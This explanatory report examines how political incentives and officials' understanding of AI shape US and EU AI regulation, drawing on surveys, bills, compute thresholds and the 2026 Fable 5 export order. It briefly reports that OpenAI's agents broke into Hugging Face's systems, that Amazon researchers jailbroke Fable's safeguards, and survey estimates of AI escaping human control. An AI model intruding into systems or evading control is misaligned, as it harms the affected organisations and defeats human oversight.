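# How political incentives and officials' technical understanding shape AI regulation

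## What decides whether an official supports a restriction on AI?

AI regulation is the set of binding rules for how companies and public bodies build, release and use artificial intelligence. The officials who make these rules are legislators, ministers, governors, agency heads and their staff. They face pressure from companies, donors, voters, parties and foreign rivals, and often have little technical knowledge of the systems they regulate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

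A restriction is a binding rule or order that limits how anyone builds, releases or uses AI, or that attaches duties to doing so. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The accord is voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so it is not a restriction, although it may shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time.

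### Kinds of restriction and who decides them

Passing a statute takes the most agreement. In Congress and nearly every US state, two chambers have to pass a bill, and the president or governor can then sign or veto it. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. In a parliamentary system, the ministers who propose a bill usually command a majority, so they have fewer people to persuade. The leading US federal bill in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

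A president can issue an executive order alone, but it mainly binds his own agencies. Executive Order 14434, also of September 29, requires them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It places no duty on private parties, and only Congress can change the definition of AI in statute. An earlier order, number 14365 of December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. Lawsuits and funding were the available tools because a president cannot strike down a state law by himself, as the privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

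Export controls limit what a country's companies may sell abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides many of them licence by licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this leaves to the executive branch. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let the chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. In November it tightened controls with an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. None of these steps needed a vote in Congress. Members of both parties now want to write chip limits into the annual defence bill, which would take part of the decision away from the department.

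An agency can make rules only under powers that a statute gives it, and disputes are often about whether it has those powers. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about federal law overriding state law (preemption). Under the proposal, federal law would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the state law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

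Officials can also delay or repeal an existing rule. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The new law relies on notices to the public and, in EPIC's view, drops important safety and testing requirements. A broader attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

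The officials who decide on AI restrictions answer to different people. A governor who can veto a bill answers to voters across the state, a committee member answers to one district and to party leaders, and a licensing official at the Commerce Department answers to no voters. The same argument about a danger can therefore persuade one official and not another.

### Belief and incentive

An official's decision depends on their beliefs about what the rule will do and on their political incentives. The beliefs concern how likely the harm is, how much of it the rule would prevent, and what the rule would cost. Technical understanding affects all three. It means knowing enough about how AI systems work and fail to judge claims about them and foresee a rule's effects. Political incentives are anything the official stands to gain or lose personally: votes, money, party standing, career or blame.

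Outsiders can't easily tell whether an official's position reflects political incentives or technical understanding. A legislator who votes against an audit requirement may think audits are useless, or may think they are useful but fear a primary challenge. A briefing on audits could change the legislator's vote in the first case, but would do little in the second, where the legislator already thinks audits are useful.

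Political scientists usually start by assuming that officials want to be re-elected. Mayhew (1975), in *Congress*, treated members of the US Congress as interested only in re-election, though he conceded that this assumption "does some violence to the facts". He defended it by pointing out that, over the previous century, a growing share of each Congress had sought and won another term. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, explains that Mayhew's members spend their time advertising themselves, claiming credit for benefits, and taking positions. Position-taking matters a great deal for AI because a legislator can benefit politically from a speech against AI companies whether or not any bill passes.

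Officials have goals besides re-election, and Magazinnik's lecture lists good policy, professional advancement and a majority for their party. The think tank R Street Institute goes further in *Rethinking member ambition and the reelection goal*, asking why legislators who cared only about re-election would cut their own staff budgets and leave so much power with party leaders.

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular acts than about winning credit for popular ones. To avoid blame, they keep awkward matters off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass responsibility to others, or join a side once it is winning. They will even give up discretion that could have earned them credit. The theory alone does not predict whether an official will support a restriction on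 AI, because an official can fear blame for a disaster that a rule would have stopped, and can equally fear blame for a rule that lost the district a data centre. The research note *On credit and blame* cautions that analysts often invoke both motives without understanding them well.

Unelected officials also have careers and reputations to protect. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reviews a book on nine US regulatory programmes edited by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who found agency officials preoccupied with avoiding catastrophe. What counts as a catastrophe varies by agency. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration most fear approving a drug that turns out to cause birth defects or cancer, and worry much less about patients who die waiting for an unapproved drug. Agency officials fear ridicule almost as much as catastrophe. The workplace-safety agency got into more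 trouble for requiring split toilet seats and warning farmers about slippery manure than for anything important it did. Wilson thought that much of what critics took for empire-building was defensive. If he was right, an AI regulator's strictness will depend heavily on which failure its staff learn to fear most.

### Who pays and who benefits

According to DeLong, Wilson's best-known contribution sorts regulation by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. When both are spread widely, the result is majoritarian politics. When both fall on identifiable groups, those groups compete in interest-group politics. Client politics arises when a few benefit at everyone's expense. When a few bear the costs of something that benefits everyone, the result is what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, presumably because somebody has to take up the cause of people who are not organised.

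Clean air regulation is the textbook case of the last kind. Each citizen gains a little from it and has little reason to organise, while the costs of environmental rules, Melnick explains, tend to fall heavily on a relatively small number of companies. A safety duty on frontier developers distributes costs and benefits in the same way. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations would put the direct cost on a handful of firms, which know exactly what they stand to lose, and would spread the benefit over people who may never hear of the bill. A federal law that only cancelled state AI rules would look more like client politics.

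The fit is loose, though. DeLong passes on a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed, as is the case for much AI policy. The pattern may also change over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the most visible costs of restraint will grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to rely on AI. A cost that falls on five companies today could later fall on millions of voters who use AI.

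Officials have even less to gain politically from a diffuse benefit when the benefit is a harm that never happens. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across US counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but, on average, not for preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness saved about fifteen dollars of future damage. Healy and Malhotra suggest this may be because relief is paid to individuals and covered in the news, while preparedness may pay off years after the incumbent has left, and no one can observe the flood damage it prevented.

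In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the inference that voters do not care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities backed more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief, and held to that view when it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Because survey answers don't commit people to anything, they also examined the disaster prevention ballot measures in a national database and found that these passed as often as other measures. The two studies can be reconciled, because a ballot measure asks voters directly about prevention, while a strengthened levee mostly goes unnoticed. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. An official's estimate of the personal payoff from a preventive rule can therefore also be wrong.

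### Scarce attention and the information subsidy

A legislator has little time to form beliefs about the rule itself. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models a legislator's office as a small enterprise with fixed amounts of time, staff and knowledge. The legislator cares about many issues, so working on one leaves less time for the others. Lobbyists specialize, so they can save the legislator time. One senator, quoted in the paper from an older study, said a lobbyist could tell him in half an hour what would take him hours to learn by reading.

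An information subsidy, which Hall and Deardorff call simply a subsidy, is research, drafting and argument that a lobbyist supplies free to an official who lacks time or staff. It includes policy analysis, labour, and political intelligence such as counts of how members plan to vote. They compare it to a matching grant because the office has to put in work of its own. For example, if a member likes an amendment that a lobbyist suggests, the member might tell an assistant to drop other work and develop it with the lobbyist. The office then does more on that issue and less on a lower priority.

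On this theory, lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, because an opponent would waste the help and an undecided member might. This explains why lobbyists focus on their allies, which had puzzled scholars who saw lobbying as persuasion or vote-buying, since either would be aimed at undecided members. The theory also predicts that groups with no campaign money can get access to sympathetic offices if their research is useful. That is encouraging for a small AI safety organisation, but less so for one that hopes to convert its opponents.

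### A simple decision rule

A small formula helps to keep belief and incentive apart. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. An official supports a restriction if

s(p·r·L − C) + E > 0

Here p is the probability of harm as the official sees it, L is the size of the harm, r is the share of that harm the rule would prevent, and C is the rule's cost to society. The bracket is the rule's net value as policy. The weight s is how much the official cares about good policy, and E is the official's personal benefit from supporting the rule, which is negative if support would hurt them.

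Let L = 100, r = 0.5, C = 5 and s = 0.2. The left side becomes 0.2(50p − 5) + E, or 10p − 1 + E, so the official supports the rule when p is greater than (1 − E)/10. Suppose a briefing raises the official's estimate of p from 5% to 20%.

| Personal payoff E | Belief needed for support | At 5%, before the briefing | At 20%, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 10% | opposes | supports |
| −2 | above 30% | opposes | still opposes |
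| +1 | above 0% | already supports | supports |

All three officials learned the same thing from the briefing, but only one changed position. A researcher who surveyed their beliefs would call the briefing a success, but would conclude that it had mostly failed if they counted only changed positions.

Other terms can matter as much as p. If the official thinks the rule would prevent only a tenth of the harm (r = 0.1), the threshold for p at E = 0 rises from 10% to 50%. Convincing someone that AI is dangerous therefore does little to win their support if they think the proposed rule would not work. For an official who cares more about policy (s = 0.5), the threshold at E = −2 is only 18%, so the same briefing would be enough. Doubling C to 10 doubles the threshold at E = 0, to 20%. *The Closing Window* suggests one way to keep C down, which is to let people keep using existing AI systems while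 restraining the development of new ones.

Information can also change E, so a poll might sway an official who has misread the voters more than a lecture on machine learning would. If that official puts the payoff at −2 and then learns that it is really 0, the belief needed to support the restriction falls from 30% to 10%.

The formula treats support as a yes or no, whereas the legislators Hall and Deardorff describe differ mainly in how hard they work for a cause they already favour. More seriously, it treats p and E as independent. An official who would lose a donor or an ally by backing a rule has a motive to decide that the danger is small, and may do so sincerely. Hall and Deardorff quote an observation from the 1960s that "most members of Congress hear what they want to hear". When this happens, an official's stated doubts about the evidence may come from the incentive, and the official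 will resist better evidence in a way the formula does not predict.

Pressure can also determine who informs the official. A company that can pay for specialists can supply its allies with analysis every week, while a university researcher may get one meeting. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, find a similar pattern in the oversight of agencies. Challenging an agency takes a legislator a lot of effort and brings little reward, so lobbyists help the legislators who are inclined to try. If an AI agency wrote a strict rule, the members of Congress who questioned it might well rely on the regulated companies' own research.

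## What do officials know and believe about AI?

Researchers have mostly used surveys to learn what officials believe about AI. The officials who responded were usually worried about it, and many said they did not know enough to make decisions about it. But the surveys measured opinions and did not test knowledge. The most detailed ones also covered local officials and national security specialists, most of whom don't vote on national AI laws.

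### Local officials before and just after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022, so the results show what local officials thought just before and just after chatbots became famous. They are too old to show what the same officials think now.

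CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys state and local officials, drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It received 524 complete responses in the first wave and 504 in the second. Each wave had its own sample, so the study can't show whether individual officials changed their minds. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, paid for the data collection.

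Most respondents expected AI to do harm between 2025 and 2050. Across both waves, 83% expected more surveillance in their community, 69% expected more misinformation, and 56% thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely. 48% expected job losses in their community, while 17% expected gains. But 62% thought AI would increase innovation in the United States, and 51% thought it would improve local transport and infrastructure. Many had no opinion, especially on foreign affairs, where about a quarter answered "don't know".

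Between the waves, support for regulation rose and the general view of AI became much darker.

| Share of local officials who thought that | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| the government should regulate AI (all respondents) | 56% | 74% |
| the government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| the government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
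| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Neither expectations about specific effects, such as job losses or misinformation, nor support for specific policies changed significantly in the main analysis, which counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. When Hatz and colleagues treated "don't know" as missing and estimated an answer, expected benefits did fall significantly. Even so, it looks as if many officials came to support regulation without forming a much clearer idea of what AI would do. ChatGPT may have made AI an issue on which politicians needed a position. The timing fits that explanation, although Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences during that year.

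Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most harms and benefits, but Democrats were more willing to support most of the policies. Officials can therefore agree about AI's effects and still disagree about how to regulate it. Support for actual bills may also be lower than these answers suggest. For example, 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, but an official voting on a bill would also hear from the people who have to pay for it.

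In the survey, slightly more than half of officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position, and about 30% said they would. Most had little reason to study the subject, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

Hatz and colleagues also ran a small experiment within the survey. Before asking for views on AI's long-term effect, they asked some respondents to think about local children who might still be alive in 2100. This made no statistically significant difference to the answers.

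### National security practitioners in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed a group much closer to federal decisions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 practitioners and experts. The institute recruited them through professional networks and referrals from other participants, and offered each $150. About 32% of its 350 invitations led to a completed survey.

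Most respondents (87%) serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Department of Defense and 17% in Congress or one of its support agencies. The group includes former officials and academics as well as current officials. Because 85% of respondents deal with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs, they may know and care far more about AI than a typical general or ambassador.

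The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. It is also behind the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. The funding is no reason to dismiss the results, but they warrant caution because of how participants were recruited. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who already see AI as an important policy issue.

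The survey ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026. According to Tkeshelashvili, quoted in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), it opened soon after the arrival of Claude Mythos, a frontier model from Anthropic, and closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The answers therefore record opinion before news of the break-in, which may have made the same people more worried.

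Respondents' median estimate for the arrival of "AGI-like" systems, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032, and 80% expected such systems by 2035. The median date for the move from AGI-like systems to superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents said it would never happen.

They disagreed much more about control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, confuses this median with a share of respondents, reporting that 33% of them expected a loss of control. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as very confident that it would happen, which a median of 33% doesn't support.

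Among survey respondents who gave concrete answers to two questions about catastrophic risk, 61% judged the risk to be at or above the level they found acceptable. The first question was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and the second was how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both, partly because 24% of those asked about acceptable risk said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

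Of those 56, about 25 put the actual risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range, and 22 put it lower. The 61% is about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. The ranges are also fairly wide. Someone who thought the risk was 1% and would have accepted 4% could count as "at or above" their limit, because both numbers fall between 1% and 5%. The question was about catastrophe, although Tkeshelashvili presented the result at the launch as being about losing control of AI.

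The survey also asked what the national security community most fails to understand about AI. Many respondents wrote that it underestimates how fast AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government depends on companies whose claims it cannot check. A few thought that officials expect too much of AI in some areas and too little in others.

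These comments come from people who have watched their colleagues deal with AI, so they are better evidence than an outsider's impression. But respondents were asked to name a gap, so they would have complained about even a fairly well-informed community.

### Do officials use AI themselves?

Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. About six in ten used AI at least once a day. They most often used it for background research on policies and issues (42%) and for writing and editing (40%). The share who said AI informs their view of a topic was 27%, up from 17% in 2025 and about the same as for experts and web searches.

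In a Penta survey reported by Axios, 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats used AI daily, while 5% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats avoided it altogether. Axios does not give the response rate or explain how Penta chose respondents, so these percentages may not hold for the federal government as a whole.

Elected politicians seem to use AI less. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they never or rarely use it, including several in senior posts. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no." Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he had ever used it. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a primer on AI.

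Other members of Congress use AI constantly. Senator John Hickenlooper, who is 74, was amazed that any senator did not. Senator Angus King asked the chatbot Claude for figures on wind and solar capacity during a hearing in April 2026, before he questioned the energy secretary (Bobic and Larreal, 2026, *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI*). King told Bobic and Larreal that Claude was very useful for data but that he was more careful with its analysis.

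The two Axios reports are compatible. Penta surveyed staff as well as policymakers, and some of the politicians who avoid AI told Otterbein and colleagues that their staff use it. Two dozen politicians are also a small part of a group that includes 535 members of Congress and 50 governors, and reporters do not choose interviewees at random. The interviews establish that some powerful legislators have no experience with AI, but not how common this is.

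It is also unclear how much using AI helps someone regulate it. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, told Axios that politicians have to understand what AI can do before they can decide what to do about it. Pallone replied, through a spokesperson, that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. People can recognise a harm without using the product, but legislators still have to know which substances a drug law should cover, just as they have to know which models a frontier AI law should cover.

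Chatting with an AI system provides only some of that knowledge. A person who uses Claude every day will notice that it has improved since last year, and may notice some of its mistakes. They won't learn how a developer tests for dangerous abilities, or whether the company can take back a model after publishing its "weights" (the file of numbers needed to run it). Personal experience can also mislead. Senator Tim Kaine said the only AI he was familiar with was a tool that summarised email chains and was often wrong. Someone who judged frontier models by that tool would badly underestimate them.

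Penta's 27% raises another problem, because an official who asks a chatbot about an AI bill may be getting advice from the product of a company that the bill would regulate. The answer may be fair, but the official would need some independent knowledge to judge whether it is.

### What members of Congress say in public

Another way to study beliefs is to read what politicians have said. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attempts this for every sitting member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI, and GPT-4o scored the statements on how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. The exercise cost a few hundred dollars.

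Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members had taken AGI seriously in their statements. The post lists 21 names: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. The most worried members were mainly Democrats, but the scores otherwise showed little connection between ideology and concern about a threat to humanity.

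Not everyone who took AGI seriously wanted to slow it down. By the author's reading, seven of the 21 worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. Convincing a legislator that AGI is coming soon may therefore lead them to support faster development.

The author warns that the scores are subjective and noisy, that politicians change their minds, and that AI wrote much of the code with little checking. Spot checks of the quotes found at least one small mistake.

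A bigger problem is that many public statements may be the position-taking that Mayhew described. A commenter on the post who had recently started working in politics similarly objected that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has flaws that can be used as an excuse. The silence of the 151 members with no substantial quotes is just as hard to interpret, since they may know nothing about AI or may see no advantage in sharing their views.

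The IST survey hints that private and public views differ. Of the 42 experts who answered its cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory regulation to reduce cyber risks from AI. According to the institute's press release, the strong support for mandatory rules in the anonymous survey has not led to broad public calls for them.

### How well do officials understand AI?

These studies do not establish that officials lack an understanding of AI, though the claim is plausible. The best evidence for it is from 2022 and 2023, when slightly more than half of local officials said they felt inadequately informed. Comments from national security practitioners also support the claim, and some committee leaders admit to having no experience with the technology.

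None of this measures understanding directly. Hatz and colleagues asked officials whether they felt informed, and the IST survey asked respondents which AI concepts they were familiar with, but people are often poor judges of their own knowledge. An official who has read one article may feel well informed, while Don Beyer, a congressman who went back to university to study machine learning, may be more aware of what he doesn't know. The share of officials who feel informed could therefore fall as they learn more about AI.

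A proper test of what officials know about AI would ask questions with checkable answers. Researchers could show officials a bill's definition of "frontier model", describe five AI systems, and ask which of them the bill would cover. They could also ask whether a developer can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it. Officials might do badly, or they might do better than their critics expect, particularly if they could ask their staff for help, as they would in real life.

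Without testing what respondents know, it is easy to mistake a difference in priorities for ignorance. IST reports in its press release that 87% of respondents thought AI could infer sensitive information from open sources, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats. It suggests that a lack of technical expertise may partly explain the mismatch. A simpler explanation is that respondents could choose only three threats, and someone who fully understands the problem might still think that AI-enabled biological weapons are worse.

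Officials who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Hatz and colleagues started from random samples, but their respondents came from somewhat larger, better-educated and more Democratic places than average. In the 2022 wave, for example, the median township respondent came from an area where Democrats won 48% of the 2020 vote, compared with 39% for townships in general. The IST sample is much further from random. In both surveys, officials with no interest in AI had less reason to take part, so the results could understate how many know little about it.

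The studies also don't show whether more understanding would make officials stricter. A Republican senator told Otterbein and colleagues, anonymously, that low use of AI had contributed to a knee-jerk negative reaction among several lawmakers. *What Washington Says About AGI* suggests the opposite, because three of the members most concerned about AI safety have technical backgrounds: Beyer, the physicist Bill Foster, and Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree. But it chose these examples from the members who were already most concerned, and did not count technically trained members who were relaxed about AI. Beyer may also have gone back to university because he was already worried.

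In the surveys, most local officials expected serious harms from AI even though many felt poorly informed about it, and by 2023 three quarters of them wanted regulation. This is good reason to reject the claim that officials are complacent because they do not understand the technology. They may still lack the knowledge to choose between rules. An official can be right that AI is dangerous and not know whether a bill should cover developers or users, or where to set a computing threshold.

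## How does limited technical understanding change the rules that get made?

An official who wants to restrict AI has to choose what the rule covers, how to measure it and what companies must do. These choices determine how much harm the rule prevents and what it costs, which are r and C in the decision formula. Officials who lack the technical understanding to judge these choices may pass a rule that prevents almost no harm or one that stops a lot of harmless work, and they may not find out which until companies start to comply.

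### Definitions

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it listed the techniques that would count as AI. These included machine learning, but also "statistical approaches" and "search and optimization methods", which cover a lot of software that few people would call AI. A bank that scored loan applicants with a simple regression formula, as banks had done for decades, would have been running a high-risk AI system. The final 2024 law dropped the list. Its definition depends on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs, and it excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The Commission may have known how broad its list was and preferred it to a definition that companies could argue didn't cover them.

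New York City's Local Law 144 defines automated hiring tools in a way that makes violations hard to detect. Since July 2023, the law has required employers who screen candidates with an automated tool to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary of it. But under the city's rules, a tool only counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gave a score. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers whose tools fall outside the definition don't have to publish anything. Business groups had pressed the city for a narrow scope, so the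 definition may have resulted as much from lobbying as from a drafting mistake.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Officials who support rules for frontier models usually worry about particular abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can measure those abilities before a model exists, and testers often disagree about them afterwards. Legislators have therefore based their rules on the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train the model, which they can count.

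The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

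Compute appealed to the drafters for several reasons. Developers have to budget for it before they start training, so everyone can know in advance whether a rule will apply. It is easy to calculate and fairly hard to hide. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because a run of 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars.

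The drafters based the numbers on the models of the time. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in late 2023, when the leading model was GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2×10^25. The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and was above every publicly known model at the time.

A fixed number goes out of date as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model whose training took just over 10^26 operations, so that SB 53 covers it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same ability needs a third as much compute after one year and a ninth after two:

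10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1×10^25

A newcomer could then build a model with that ability and stay far below California's line. The model would still be just above the EU's line, but only for about five more weeks.

A threefold yearly gain in efficiency is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold. The assumed rate greatly affects how long a threshold lasts.

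| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time until the ability needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 3.1×10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3× | 1.1×10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 4× | 6.3×10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 5.3× | 3.6×10^24 | 1.4 years |

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may not get cheaper at the same rate as text prediction. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, traced most of the efficiency gain to a change in model design whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, small developers have gained much less than average, and cheap training runs will take longer to produce powerful abilities.

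A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and copy some of the large model's abilities using a fraction of the compute. Many newer models also do better when they compute for longer before answering, and a threshold for training compute does not count this extra computation.

The same threshold can also become too strict. Developers use more compute each year, so more and more models exceed 10^25. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 might be unremarkable a few years later but still be subject to requirements meant for dangerous models.

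Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept most of these limits but defend thresholds as a first filter. They think regulators should use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence, such as tests of a model's abilities, to decide what its developer has to do. A false alarm then leads only to some paperwork and testing. Missing a risky model is more serious, because nobody examines it further. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to be of much use.

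The EU's threshold is fairly close to a filter. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and can change the threshold without a new law. California is less flexible. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

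Even the best-informed drafters had nothing better than compute on which to base a threshold in 2023, so the choice does not show that legislators were ignorant. Ignorance does more damage later, if officials come to treat the threshold as a measure of danger and see no reason to revise it.

### When nobody in government can judge

Officials who can't compare their options often put off the choice, which also spares them the blame for a wrong one. A recent example is an executive order that President Trump signed in 2026. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* explains that the order created a voluntary framework under which developers of advanced models give the authorities access before a wider release. The government had not yet set up the clearinghouse meant to handle this when Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on June 9, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking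 Anthropic the impossible*.

In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody objected. Officials may have been satisfied, since parts of the government had helped test the model's safeguards, or nobody may have been responsible for approving or rejecting the release. Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the order, while the company said it had explicit approval.

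A government that cannot assess a model has to rely on others to tell it what the model can do. SB 53 writes this reliance into law by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, while letting them set the thresholds at which a capability counts as potentially catastrophic. This is a reasonable way to regulate companies that know more than the state does, and a fixed list of tests might have become outdated even faster than a compute threshold. Still, officials who read a framework learn about the danger in the company's own terms, and will struggle to tell whether its thresholds are strict or lenient.

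Help from a second company does not fully solve the problem. In June 2026, Anthropic told the White House that Fable's safeguards worked, while Amazon told it that Amazon researchers had got past them. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. A single demonstration by one company reportedly prompted the order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

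Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Anthropic considered Mythos so good at finding software flaws that it gave access only to selected partners. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, which ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* describes as smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests.

Anthropic and the administration had argued since 2025 about AI regulation and chip exports, and officials had accused the company of producing "woke AI", as Mint's *Damage control?* recounts. Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

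A second dispute began around the start of June, when the White House threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without being threatened.

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took such concerns to senior officials, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*). Axios reported calls from at least five other companies on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and the next morning.

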